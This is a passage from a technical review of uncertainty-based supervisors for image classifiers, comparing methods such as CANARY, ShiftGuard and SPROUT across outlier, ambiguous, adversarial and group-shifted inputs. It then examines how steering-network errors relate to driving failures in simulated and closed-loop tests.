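Even a well-computed softmax score leaves a gap between the supervised accuracy and the perfect-ordering bound, the accuracy that a perfect ranking would give. Rabanser and Papernot prove that, with high probability, the gap is no larger than a sum of five terms:

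$$\text{gap} \le \varepsilon_{\text{ambiguity}} + \varepsilon_{\text{classifier}} + \varepsilon_{\text{ranking}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{practice}}$$

The ambiguity term is the average chance that even the best possible classifier would be wrong about an accepted image. Its effect was tested with new human labels for the CIFAR images. Supervised accuracy was lower at every acceptance rate on the images whose labels disagreed most. A side experiment with the language model Gemma 3 gives an idea of the size of the effect. On multiple-choice exam questions, its excess AURC was 0.018 for the easiest quarter and 0.316 for the noisiest. The split relied on how well people and language models agreed, so the noisy quarter probably also includes questions that are merely hard.

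The classifier term measures how much worse the classifier does on the accepted images than the best possible one. Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks (a very small one, a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-50) on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 car models. The more capable networks came closer to the bound. The summary measure was again excess AURC, which depends on accuracy, so part of that improvement may come only from the larger networks making fewer errors.

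The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong images. If $q(x)$ is the true probability that the prediction for image $x$ is correct, a perfect supervisor with acceptance rate $a$ accepts the share $a$ of images with the highest $q$. Call that set $A^*$ and the set actually accepted $A$. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{ranking}} = \mathbb{E}[q(x) \mid x \in A^*] - \mathbb{E}[q(x) \mid x \in A]$$

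To isolate this term, they kept the network design fixed and changed how they obtained the score. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, while an ensemble of five networks narrowed it the most. Galil and colleagues got better results from temperature scaling, which raised the AUROC of most of their 523 classifiers, although it lowered that of some. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may explain part of the difference, since with more classes there are more ways for a change in temperature to reverse the order of two images' scores.

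In another test of the ranking, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict from the classifier's internal features whether each prediction was wrong. On CIFAR-10, the small network barely improved on the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100 and the car photographs, it clearly beat a single network's confidence but not an ensemble's. On harder tasks, then, a single network's features contain information about errors that its softmax score does not capture.

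The sample term covers chance effects in a test set of $n$ images. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many images halve it. This term comes from a standard statistical inequality and was not tested separately. The practice term covers imperfect training, tied scores and, most importantly, shifted inputs. The gap widened as CIFAR-10 images were corrupted more severely, and also when a classifier trained on tissue samples from some hospitals was tested on samples from another.

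The five terms overlap, so they aren't separate shares of the gap. Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten clear images right, and the supervisor accepts eight images, one of them misclassified. Supervised accuracy is 7/8 and the bound is 1, so the gap is 12.5 percentage points. The classifier term is the full 12.5 points, because the best possible classifier would have got the misclassified image right. The ranking term is also the full 12.5 points, because a perfect supervisor would have rejected that image.

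### CANARY: adding a feature distance to the softmax score

Shin and Kim designed CANARY to use the information in the features without giving up the softmax score. It works with any classifier that has finished training, as long as the engineer can read its features:

1. Run the classifier on its training images and keep the features of those it classifies correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most and remove them. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, this leaves 256 of the 768 dimensions.
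3. For a new image, measure the distance in the remaining dimensions to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class.
4. Convert both scores to percentiles by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images. Let $s_m$ be the share of these images whose maximum softmax score is no higher than the new image's, and $s_r$ the share whose distance is larger.
5. Combine the two percentiles into one confidence score:

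$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

Shin and Kim choose the weight $w$ using ordinary validation images and no shifted ones. They pick the value that gives the best AUROC on one half of the images, check it on the other half, and average over five random splits.

In an invented example, image A has $s_m = 0.30$ and $s_r = 0.02$, so the classifier is fairly confident, but the features are unusual for the predicted class. Image B has $s_m = 0.20$ and $s_r = 0.60$. The softmax score alone ranks A as the safer prediction. With $w = 0.8$, A scores −1.75 and B scores −1.39, so the supervisor would reject A first. With $w = 0.95$, A scores −1.34 and B scores −1.55, so it would reject B first, as the softmax score alone would.

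Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers under 77 conditions each, for a total of 385 tests. Seventy-five of the conditions are artificial corruptions (15 types at five strengths). The other two are ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are especially hard for classifiers, and ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. CANARY matched or beat the maximum softmax score in 382 of the 385 tests on excess AURC and in 379 on AUROC, and its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. The strongest of the 19 other scores, which also combines softmax with a feature measure, did so in 289 tests on excess AURC.

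The improvements are consistent but small. The table lists the classifiers by how well their softmax score ranks errors on clean images.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean | Softmax AUROC, clean | Weight $w$ | Softmax AUROC, shifted | CANARY AUROC, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.8% | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
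| Swin-B | 85.3% | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.7% | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

CANARY helps EfficientNet-B4 most, lowering its AUGRC from 0.1553 to 0.1533. This means two fewer undetected errors per 1,000 images, averaged over all thresholds. The count of 382 is also weak evidence about natural changes, because 375 of the 385 conditions are artificial corruptions. The gains on natural changes are larger, however. On ImageNet-R, the AUROC for EfficientNet-B4 rises from 0.813 to 0.841.

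The table also shows what Shin and Kim call the headroom law: the worse the softmax score ranks errors on clean images, the more the distance adds. If the softmax score already ranks most errors near the top, adding the distance can move few others up, and much of the information in the distance is already in the softmax score. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all training images raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 percentage points, but only about 0.2 points of that gain remained after fusion with the softmax score. Tuning $w$ gave the distance a weight of 0.05 for ViT-B/16 and 0.30 for EfficientNet-B4, which reflects the same pattern.

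To check whether the network's design alone was the cause, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in the last stage of training. CANARY added 0.08 percentage points of AUROC on shifted images to the version with a clean softmax AUROC of 0.878, and 0.42 points to the one with 0.865. The second version is slightly more accurate, so its larger gain goes with its lower softmax AUROC and not with lower accuracy. This is only one pair of networks, and the change in training may have altered their features as well as their softmax scores. Shin and Kim describe the law as a regularity across nine ImageNet classifiers that they have not derived mathematically.

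When they removed anywhere from 0 to 512 directions in step 2, the combined AUROC for Swin-B changed by less than 0.001, while CANARY's total gain for that network was 0.008. This weakens their explanation that the distance helps because step 2 removes what the softmax score already contains. The combination in step 5 seems to discard the redundant part by itself.

CANARY needs little memory and computing time. For ViT-B/16, the stored features take up about 0.6 gigabytes, and scoring an image adds about 50 microseconds on a desktop graphics card. CANARY can't catch an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class.

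### ShiftGuard: a simpler distance that made things worse

With ShiftGuard, Gogulapati tested whether a distance score lets a supervisor accept more images under a guaranteed error limit. The classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, had 92.9% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. The score was the simple distance to the centre of the predicted class. Gogulapati combined it with the maximum softmax score and entropy by fitting a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the three scores into a probability of error.

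The certified acceptance rates below are for an error limit of 5%. They use the Clopper-Pearson bound with the Bonferroni correction.

| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images | Certified acceptance, 250 calibration images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
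| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | none | none | 62.0% |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 34 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Adding the distance made the supervisor worse on every measure in the table. With 1,000 calibration images, the combined score accepted four percentage points fewer images than entropy alone, and its error rate on the images it accepted was slightly higher (2.21% against 2.05%). With only 250 calibration images, no threshold for the combined score met the limit, so the supervisor had to reject every image. When labelled images are scarce, the bound is so wide that even a few extra errors push it over the limit.

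Gogulapati resampled the test images 2,000 times and found that the combined score's AUROC deficit, about 0.04, was too large to be explained by which images were in the test set. But the result comes from one training run of one network, and resampling the images doesn't show whether a second run would give the same ranking. Gogulapati has not yet tested ShiftGuard on shifted images and did not try the stronger distance scores that others have developed.

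### Why both results can hold

The headroom law offers a partial explanation. Gogulapati's softmax score had an AUROC of 0.923 on clean CIFAR-10 images, well above that of any of the five ImageNet classifiers in the CANARY experiments, so there was little room for improvement. Rabanser and Papernot also found that internal features added almost nothing to the classifier's own confidence on CIFAR-10. When Shin and Kim tried CANARY on two CIFAR-100 networks, the average gains in AUROC were only 0.001 and 0.004, and a different score did better than CANARY on both.

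A lack of headroom can explain why the distance did not help, but not why it did harm. A likely cause of the harm is the way Gogulapati combined the scores. Logistic regression is fitted to give good error probabilities over all images rather than to rank them well, and its weights were based on only 76 errors. It also uses each score in units of its standard deviation. The maximum softmax scores averaged 0.981 with a standard deviation of 0.074, so predictions with scores of 0.9999 and 0.999 differ by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. A moderate difference in distance can therefore reverse their order, even though the softmax order is more reliable.

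CANARY avoids this by using percentiles, which spread out the crowded scores near 1, so a small difference between two confident predictions can still count. It also tunes $w$ directly for the AUROC, which can leave the distance with very little influence when it doesn't help. The errors in the ShiftGuard results fit this explanation. The combined score added the most errors among the most trusted half of the images, with 34 errors against 8. When the supervisor accepted 90% of the images, the difference had nearly disappeared, at 286 against 281.

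The two distances also differ in quality. ShiftGuard summarises each class by a single centre, calculated from about 93 images, while CANARY compares a new image with all the correctly classified training images of a class. Neither paper tests both methods on the same network, so how much each difference matters is unknown. Gogulapati lists the overlap with confidence, the logistic regression and the simple distance as possible causes, but tests none of them.

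### SPROUT: a wrapper for classifiers with hidden internals

CANARY and ShiftGuard both need the classifier's internal features, which a company that buys a finished classifier may not be able to access. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPROUT, a supervisor for that situation. SPROUT wraps around an existing classifier, computes many uncertainty measures for each prediction, and combines them into a single decision to trust or reject the prediction. The aim is to replace wrong outputs, which the rest of the system can't foresee, with missing outputs, which it can detect and handle.

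Khokhar and colleagues evaluated SPROUT on 35 datasets of images and tables with more than 20 classifiers. They report that it consistently rejected a significant portion of the wrong predictions, and sometimes all of them. This result is useful only with the acceptance rate. Success on tables is also weak evidence for success on images, because the classifiers that work best on tables are often a different kind, such as collections of decision trees.

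Combining measures helps only if they carry different information. In the ShiftGuard experiment, the maximum softmax score and entropy ranked the test images almost identically, and combining the two raised the AUROC only from 0.9230 to 0.9235.

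## Inputs on which supervision helps little or fails

In most of the experiments so far, every image belonged to one of the classifier's classes, and the supervisor had to detect wrong predictions. Outliers, ambiguous images and groups that are rare in the training data cause different problems, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

### Outliers and random noise

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson's team trained VGG16, DenseNet-121 and two Wide ResNets (WRN-28 and WRN-40) on CIFAR-10. As in their earlier test, they added 10,000 outliers to the 10,000 test images. The outliers were photographs from Tiny ImageNet, pictures of house numbers, or noise images made of randomly coloured pixels.

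The team compared three supervisors. The first uses the maximum softmax score. The second, ODIN, alters each image very slightly and relies on this change affecting familiar images more strongly than outliers. The third, OpenMax, learns the typical raw scores of each class from the training images and shifts part of the prediction to an extra "unknown" class when a new image's scores are far from typical.

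The table gives the acceptance rate at which each network regained its original accuracy. Each range covers the three supervisors.

| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 33–43% | 49–52% | 45–52% |
| VGG16 | 37–45% | 42–47% | 7–9% |
| WRN-28 | 40–44% | 39–45% | 48–53% |
| WRN-40 | 34–43% | 40–46% | 45–46% |

A perfect supervisor would accept 50%. The few figures above that must be approximate, because they are impossible if every prediction on an outlier counts as an error. Apart from VGG16 on noise, the supervisors came fairly close to the limit, although they rejected more good images when the outliers were Tiny ImageNet photographs.

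The more elaborate scores were not reliably better than the maximum softmax score. ODIN beat it on Tiny ImageNet with all four networks, but only by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points of AUROC, and did worse on house numbers with three of them. OpenMax did worse than the maximum softmax score on both sets with every network, which the team attributes to OpenMax being designed for a single fixed threshold.

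A supervisor's performance on one kind of outlier is also a poor guide to its performance on another. With WRN-28, ODIN rejected only 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 images when set to catch 95% of the noise images, but 42% when set to catch 95% of the house-number images.

With VGG16, all three supervisors did worse than chance at telling noise from real photographs. The AUROC was 0.055 for ODIN, 0.060 for OpenMax and 0.33 for the maximum softmax score. When a noise image and a photograph were paired at random, ODIN gave the noise image the higher confidence score more than 94% of the time. The noise activated the network more strongly than the training images did, so the network classified it with high confidence.

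Switching between these three scores doesn't solve the problem, because all of them depend on the network's outputs. Reversing the score would reject the noise, but would also reject the photographs the network is surest about. A second supervisor that takes the image itself as input, such as an autoencoder, would not depend on VGG16's activations, but the team didn't test one.

### More accurate networks and overfitting

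Better training often makes outliers easier to detect. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) trained VGG16 and a DenseNet in three ways: plainly, with randomly altered copies of the images, and with altered copies plus a varying learning rate. From the first method to the third, the DenseNet's accuracy rose from 89.8% to 94.6%, and the AUROC of its maximum softmax score against Tiny ImageNet rose from 0.824 to 0.875.

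The results for VGG16 were less consistent. Altered images raised its accuracy from 86.1% to 91.2% and its AUROC from 0.805 to 0.845. Adding the varying learning rate raised accuracy slightly, to 92.0%, but lowered the AUROC to 0.814.

For the extended study, the team saved each network every ten epochs and kept training after the networks had begun to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. Versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point differed in AUROC by up to 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and up to 20 on house numbers. Poor tuning of ODIN and OpenMax could explain some of this variation, but the maximum softmax score also varied, and it has no settings to tune.

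VGG16 became highly confident on noise inputs only late in training. Versions with an accuracy between 85% and 92% did not have the problem, but later, more accurate ones did. The team attributes this to overfitting, which is plausible, but the evidence is mostly the timing, and the other three networks trained just as long without failing in this way. Whatever the cause, the problem can't be detected from accuracy, so engineers have to test the supervisor with the exact weights that will run in the vehicle. Switching to a different saved version of the same network may be enough to fix the problem.

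### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Even a perfect outlier detector would be an imperfect supervisor, because unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones the classifier gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that many papers blur this distinction.

| | Prediction is correct | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Accepts it, rightly | Accepts it, and the error gets through |
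| Unusual input | Rejects it, and a good answer is lost | Rejects it, rightly |

No answer can be correct for a true outlier, but a network can still classify many shifted images correctly. In one example, a network classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness and 55.2% after a stronger one. A detector that rejected all the moderately brightened images as unusual would discard about four correct answers for every error it stopped. How much brightening makes an image unusual is also a matter of choice, whereas anyone with labelled images can check whether a prediction is wrong.

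Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a classifier's errors a detector of unusual images would miss. They tested two network designs on three image collections, each paired with nine kinds of unusual input (outliers, shifted images and adversarial attacks), for 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly. In most outlier scenarios, this detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and it missed more on shifted and adversarial images.

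The share of errors that a perfect outlier detector misses depends heavily on how common outliers are. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 ordinary images wrong, and the detector stops every outlier but none of these errors. If the classifier also receives 10,000 outliers, the detector stops 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If it receives only 100 outliers, the detector stops 100 of 600, or 17%. So a detector that looks excellent on a test set that is half outliers would give little protection to a car that encounters few of them.

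Tests of outlier detection can give a misleading ranking of how well supervisors catch wrong predictions. In a comparison of six supervisors, the rankings on the two tasks differed. For example, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of wrong predictions but did not stand out at detecting unusual inputs.

Outside-the-Box draws the smallest box around the features of each class's training images and rejects anything that falls outside. One misclassified training image with odd features can stretch the box a long way. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and Guérin's team tried leaving misclassified images out when fitting the boxes. On average over the 54 scenarios, this raised the share of wrong predictions the supervisor caught from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of its rejections were still justified.

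### Separate scores for outliers and misclassifications

If detecting misclassifications and detecting outliers are different problems, a supervisor can use a score for each. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* tests a design that accepts a prediction only if an outlier score and the maximum softmax score each pass a separate threshold. The test sets mix ordinary images with near outliers (photographs of similar things) or far outliers (such as handwritten digits or textures). The table shows the AURC (lower is better) for the maximum softmax score alone and with the best outlier score added.

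| Test images | Maximum softmax alone | Best second score added | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with near outliers | 0.203 | 0.196 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 with far outliers | 0.368 | 0.313 | 15% |
| ImageNet with near outliers | 0.241 | 0.226 | 6% |
| ImageNet with far outliers | 0.098 | 0.077 | 21% |

The second score helps against far outliers but does little against near ones. The figures are optimistic because this version of AURC is calculated with the best pair of thresholds and the table shows results for the best second score. No second score was best in every case. The one that helped most with far outliers on CIFAR-100 made almost no difference on ImageNet.

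In a smaller experiment that comes closer to real use, the team set the thresholds on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, then tested them with handwritten digits as outliers. They measured performance with an F1 score that balances the share of accepted predictions that are right against the share of familiar images that get a correct, accepted prediction. The maximum softmax score alone reached 24.4 out of 100, and both scores together reached 26.0. With thresholds chosen on the test images themselves, the figures were 27.2 and 31.9. Tuning on different outliers from those in the test therefore removed about two thirds of the benefit of adding a second score.

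Better training helped more with near outliers than any second score did. SURE+, a new training recipe that blends and distorts training images among other changes, lowered the AURC on CIFAR-100 with near outliers from 0.202 to 0.173, using the maximum softmax score alone. Part of that gain came from classification accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%. With far outliers, the gains from better training and a second score added together. SURE+ alone had an AURC of 0.314, and adding a second score based on the nearest training images lowered it to 0.253.

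### Ambiguous and adversarial inputs

An ambiguous image can closely resemble the training data, so an outlier score gives no grounds for rejecting it. Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous images with which to test this. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST digits with the highest softmax entropy and found only 18 that a person might also read in two ways.

They therefore built AmbiGuess, which generates ambiguous images in four steps:

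1. Choose two classes, such as 1 and 4, and train an autoencoder on images of those two only. It compresses each image to two numbers and reconstructs the image from them.
2. During this training, a competing network called the discriminator forces the two classes into separate clusters, with a nearly empty gap between them.
3. Pick points in the gap and reconstruct images from them. These images tend to combine features of both classes. AmbiGuess favours places where a small step changes the image a lot, which makes the results more varied.
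4. Use the discriminator to estimate the probability of each class. For the test set, keep an image only if the two probabilities differ by no more than 0.25.

The method never uses the classifier under test or its uncertainty score, so it doesn't favour any supervisor. The team produced 10,000 test images for handwritten digits and another 10,000 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

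The digit images are ambiguous, as intended. Classifiers whose training data included similar images chose the more probable class only 53% of the time, but their top two classes were the intended pair for 95% of the images. The clothing images are less realistic because many look like one item laid over another, and real items don't mix classes such as shoe and bag.

Weiss's team then tested how well 16 supervisors could tell each kind of difficult image from ordinary ones. On digits, the maximum softmax score had an AUROC of 0.96 for ambiguous images but only 0.78 or 0.79 for corrupted images, adversarial images and outliers. A score based on the distance from the training images of the predicted class had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.98 for those three kinds but 0.31 for ambiguous images, so ambiguous digits usually scored as more typical than ordinary ones.

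An autoencoder monitor perfectly detected pictures of clothing given to the digit classifier. It did no better than chance (0.49) at detecting digits given to the clothing classifier, probably because an autoencoder that can reconstruct clothing can also reconstruct simple digits. This limits an autoencoder's usefulness as the independent check that VGG16 needed.

A softmax score is therefore the right choice for ambiguous images. Mutual information is a poor one, as the blurred-sign example suggested, and its AUROC for an ensemble on the clothing pictures was only 0.57. Adding ambiguous digits to the training data can't resolve their ambiguity, but it raised the average softmax entropy on such digits from 0.73 to 1.22, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell by less than half a point. All the supervisors in the comparison worked with classifiers that had trained on ambiguous images, so the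 0.96 may be too optimistic for a classifier that has never seen one.

Adversarial images need a defence other than a supervisor. A weak attack changes an image just enough for the wrong class to win narrowly, which a softmax score detects. A stronger attack can push the wrong class's softmax score close to 100%, which makes the score useless as a warning. Distance scores and autoencoders did better against the standard attacks in the study, but an attacker who knows which supervisor is in use can target that supervisor too.

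No supervisor did well on all four kinds of image, so Weiss's team concludes that developers need several different ones. Using several causes more false alarms. If two supervisors each reject 5% of the correct predictions and the system rejects whatever either of them rejects, it will reject between 5% and 10% of the correct predictions.

### Groups within the data

A supervisor can also raise accuracy overall while lowering it for part of the data. In a hypothetical example, a classifier sorts 1,000 photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Nearly all the waterbirds in its training data were on water and nearly all the landbirds were on land, so it relies partly on the background. In 100 of the 1,000 photographs, the background doesn't match the bird.

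| | Usual background | Unusual background | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct without supervisor | 855 (95%) | 40 (40%) | 895 (89.5%) |
| Accepted by supervisor | 730 | 60 | 790 |
| Correct among accepted | 720 (98.6%) | 18 (30%) | 738 (93.4%) |

Rejecting uncertain predictions raised average accuracy by four points but lowered accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds by ten. In that group, 60% of all predictions were wrong but only 45% of the rejected ones were, so rejection lowered accuracy among the accepted predictions. The classifier is most confident when its prediction follows the background, which is misleading in these images.

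Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, worked out when this happens. They give each prediction a signed confidence, positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong. If $F(x)$ is the share of a group's predictions with a signed confidence of at most $x$, the group's accuracy at a confidence threshold $\tau$ is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

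They prove that if the signed confidences follow a bell curve (or another symmetric distribution that meets a mild condition), tightening the threshold steadily raises accuracy for groups that had at least 50% accuracy before any rejection and steadily lowers it for groups below 50%. For example, if the bell curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1 raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. If the mean is −0.5 instead, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%.

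The team tested the idea on three image datasets and two text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the supervisor rejected more inputs. When the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy fell for the worst group, typically blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training photographs. On three other datasets, including one of real bird photographs on swapped backgrounds, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the last dataset, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but unequally. With half of the inputs accepted, it had risen from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

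One of the mixed results came from classifying chest X-rays by whether the patient has fluid around the lungs. Doctors treat this with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

Recent models have the same weakness. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied CLIP and SigLIP, which classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions. For the bird photographs, they described the classes with either the words "waterbird" and "landbird" or the names of 200 species. The table shows the effect of lowering the target acceptance rate from 90% to 70%, with the margin as the confidence score.

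| Model and descriptions | Overall error | Error of the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, two words | 27.9% to 24.6% | 57.2% to 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP, two words | 37.2% to 34.7% | 73.0% to 78.6% |
| SigLIP, two words | 14.6% to 10.3% | 51.2% to 52.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 12.6% to 6.9% | 30.6% to 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP, species | 10.0% to 5.0% | 30.0% to 21.4% |
| SigLIP, species | 2.8% to 0.7% | 6.7% to 3.5% |

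As the theorem would suggest, stricter rejection hurt the worst group wherever more than half of that group's predictions were wrong at the start, and rejection helped once better descriptions had brought the group's error rate below 50%.

Using a different score can also help, but not reliably. When Sahoo and colleagues replaced the margin with the largest raw score, using the two-word descriptions, the worst group improved for all three models. But overall error at the 70% target was higher than with the margin, by 5 points for SigLIP. On another collection, which shows 60 kinds of object in six settings, the largest raw score raised the error in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points at the 80% target.

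Even when no group loses accuracy, some groups may get fewer answers. Rabanser trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with few examples of one class, and the supervisor accepted images of the other classes first. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that passing uncertain cases to a human affects groups unequally, because those cases are concentrated in under-represented groups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that can address this by withholding predictions for unfairness as well as for uncertainty.

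The most consistent remedy in these studies is to train the classifier differently. In tests by Jones and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout did slightly worse than the softmax score. When they instead trained the networks to minimise the error of the worst-performing group, the groups had similar accuracy before rejection, and rejection then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets. The method needs a group label for every training example, so engineers can use it only for groups they have already identified.

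## How classifier errors relate to driving failures

For a car, the claim by Weiss and Tonella that a supervisor keeps the network's faults from becoming system failures needs four things to be true:

- Dangerous failures start with wrong predictions on single images.
- The supervisor rejects the wrong predictions that are dangerous, and not only harmless ones.
- It rejects them early enough for the car to react.
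- The fallback is itself safe.

As an exception to the first point, Weiss and Tonella mention that software bugs and hardware faults can cause a failure even when every prediction is right. Finding out how often failures do start with wrong predictions takes experiments. Several research groups have tested the same networks both on stored images and in closed loop, where each prediction moves the car and so changes what the camera sees next.

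Most of the networks in these comparisons predict steering angles, not classes. Their errors are usually a matter of degree, depending on how far the angle is from the one a human driver or an automatic expert chose. The comparisons can therefore show how prediction errors lead to driving failures, but not how often a misread traffic sign leads to a crash.

### The same error, very different driving

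Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. Each network had to complete 25 trips among other cars and pedestrians, in a town and in weather it had never seen. It controlled only the steering, while an automatic expert handled the throttle and brakes. The team also compared each network's steering angles with the expert's on recorded drives.

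The correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips had a strength of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The team left out the worse half of the networks, which probably weakened the correlation somewhat. Still, two of the networks with the same squared error in the new town (0.0066) completed 4% and 56% of their trips.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included two side cameras, each turned 30 degrees from the direction of travel. A forward camera on an expertly driven car records the road only from roughly where the car should be. The side cameras add views closer to those from a car that has gone off course, which ordinary test sets almost entirely lack. These views test whether the network can recover from its own mistakes.

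### How errors below one degree add up

Suppose a car's front wheels point away from the correct angle by a small error $\delta$, in radians. If the wheelbase is $L$, the car's heading turns by about $\delta/L$ for every metre driven. After $d$ metres, the car is off its path by about

$$y \approx \frac{\delta\, d^2}{2L}$$

A car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a steady steering error of 0.5 degrees is 1.5 metres off course after 30 metres if nothing corrects it. At 30 km/h this takes 3.6 seconds, or 54 images at 15 images a second. If the error instead alternates between 0.5 degrees left and 0.5 degrees right from one image to the next, its average size is the same, but the car ends up about 3 centimetres off course.

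An isolated error can be much larger and still do no harm. An error of 5 degrees on one image turns the car by about 1 degree. Even if the network didn't correct this for a full second, the car would move only about 15 centimetres sideways, and normally the next image prompts a correction. A slightly longer error at a bad moment can cause a crash. Codevilla and colleagues examined two networks with similar average errors. One of them crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and its steering record contains a brief, large error in a turn.

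Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used PreScan, a commercial simulator, to look for accumulating errors. They tested two public steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 random scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. In the stored-data test, the simulator's autopilot supplied the correct steering angles, and a network failed if its average error reached 2.5 degrees. The network then steered the car through the same scenario, and failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. The follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios.

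| Network | Scenarios | Driving failures | Failures with a small average error | Safe drives with a large average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 50 | 46 | 22 | 0 |
| Chauffeur | 50 | 41 | 17 | 0 |
| Autumn | 90 | 76 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 90 | 72 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 90 | 76 | 53 | 1 |

The stored-data test missed between 41% and 79% of the driving failures. The team also looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, in which the two tests reliably agree, but found no rule that predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

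In one scenario, the error stayed below 1 degree on every stored image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors accumulating, and the arithmetic above shows that this is possible. But those errors were measured on the autopilot's images. Once the car began to drift, its camera recorded different images, on which the errors may have been much larger.

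The networks had learned from real video and drove badly in the simulator, failing 80% to 92% of the time, so there were few safe drives in which a large average error could have proved harmless. The 2.5-degree limit may also have been too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it from a drift of one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, which fits a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. If the angle is instead that of the front wheels, the car keeps turning and ends up about 4 metres off. They report that halving the limit still left many disagreements.

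### Errors in the seconds before a failure

A replication by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspected that averaging errors over a whole drive had hidden the ones that mattered. Suppose a network is off by 0.5 degrees for 57 seconds and by 12 degrees for the last three, as the car leaves the road. Its average error is about 1.1 degrees, which is within a limit of 2.5 degrees.

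The researchers trained the networks Autumn and Chauffeur for the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric model car, and for a simulated copy. Both cars drove on an 11-metre track. For each network in each setting, the researchers collected 18 runs in which blur, fog or another corruption of the camera images made the car leave the road. They measured the errors only over the last three seconds (63 images) before the car left the road. They took the correct steering angle for each image from the human driver's angle in the most similar training image. For comparison, they used 18 stretches of normal driving.

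In the simulator, the size of the error matched the outcome in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, the figures were 83% and 86%, although one row of the published table implies 81% for Chauffeur. When the team averaged the error over the whole run instead, they missed 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's, much as Ul Haq's team had.

This is encouraging for supervisors, which judge each image rather than averaging over a drive. The failures followed a stretch of clearly wrong predictions that a supervisor could in principle have rejected. However, the researchers found each stretch by looking back from the moment the car left the road, so they did not show that anyone could have foreseen the failure. In three seconds at top speed, the car also covers about 4 metres, more than a third of a lap, and it may already be off course for part of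 that. The drift could therefore have caused some of the large errors.

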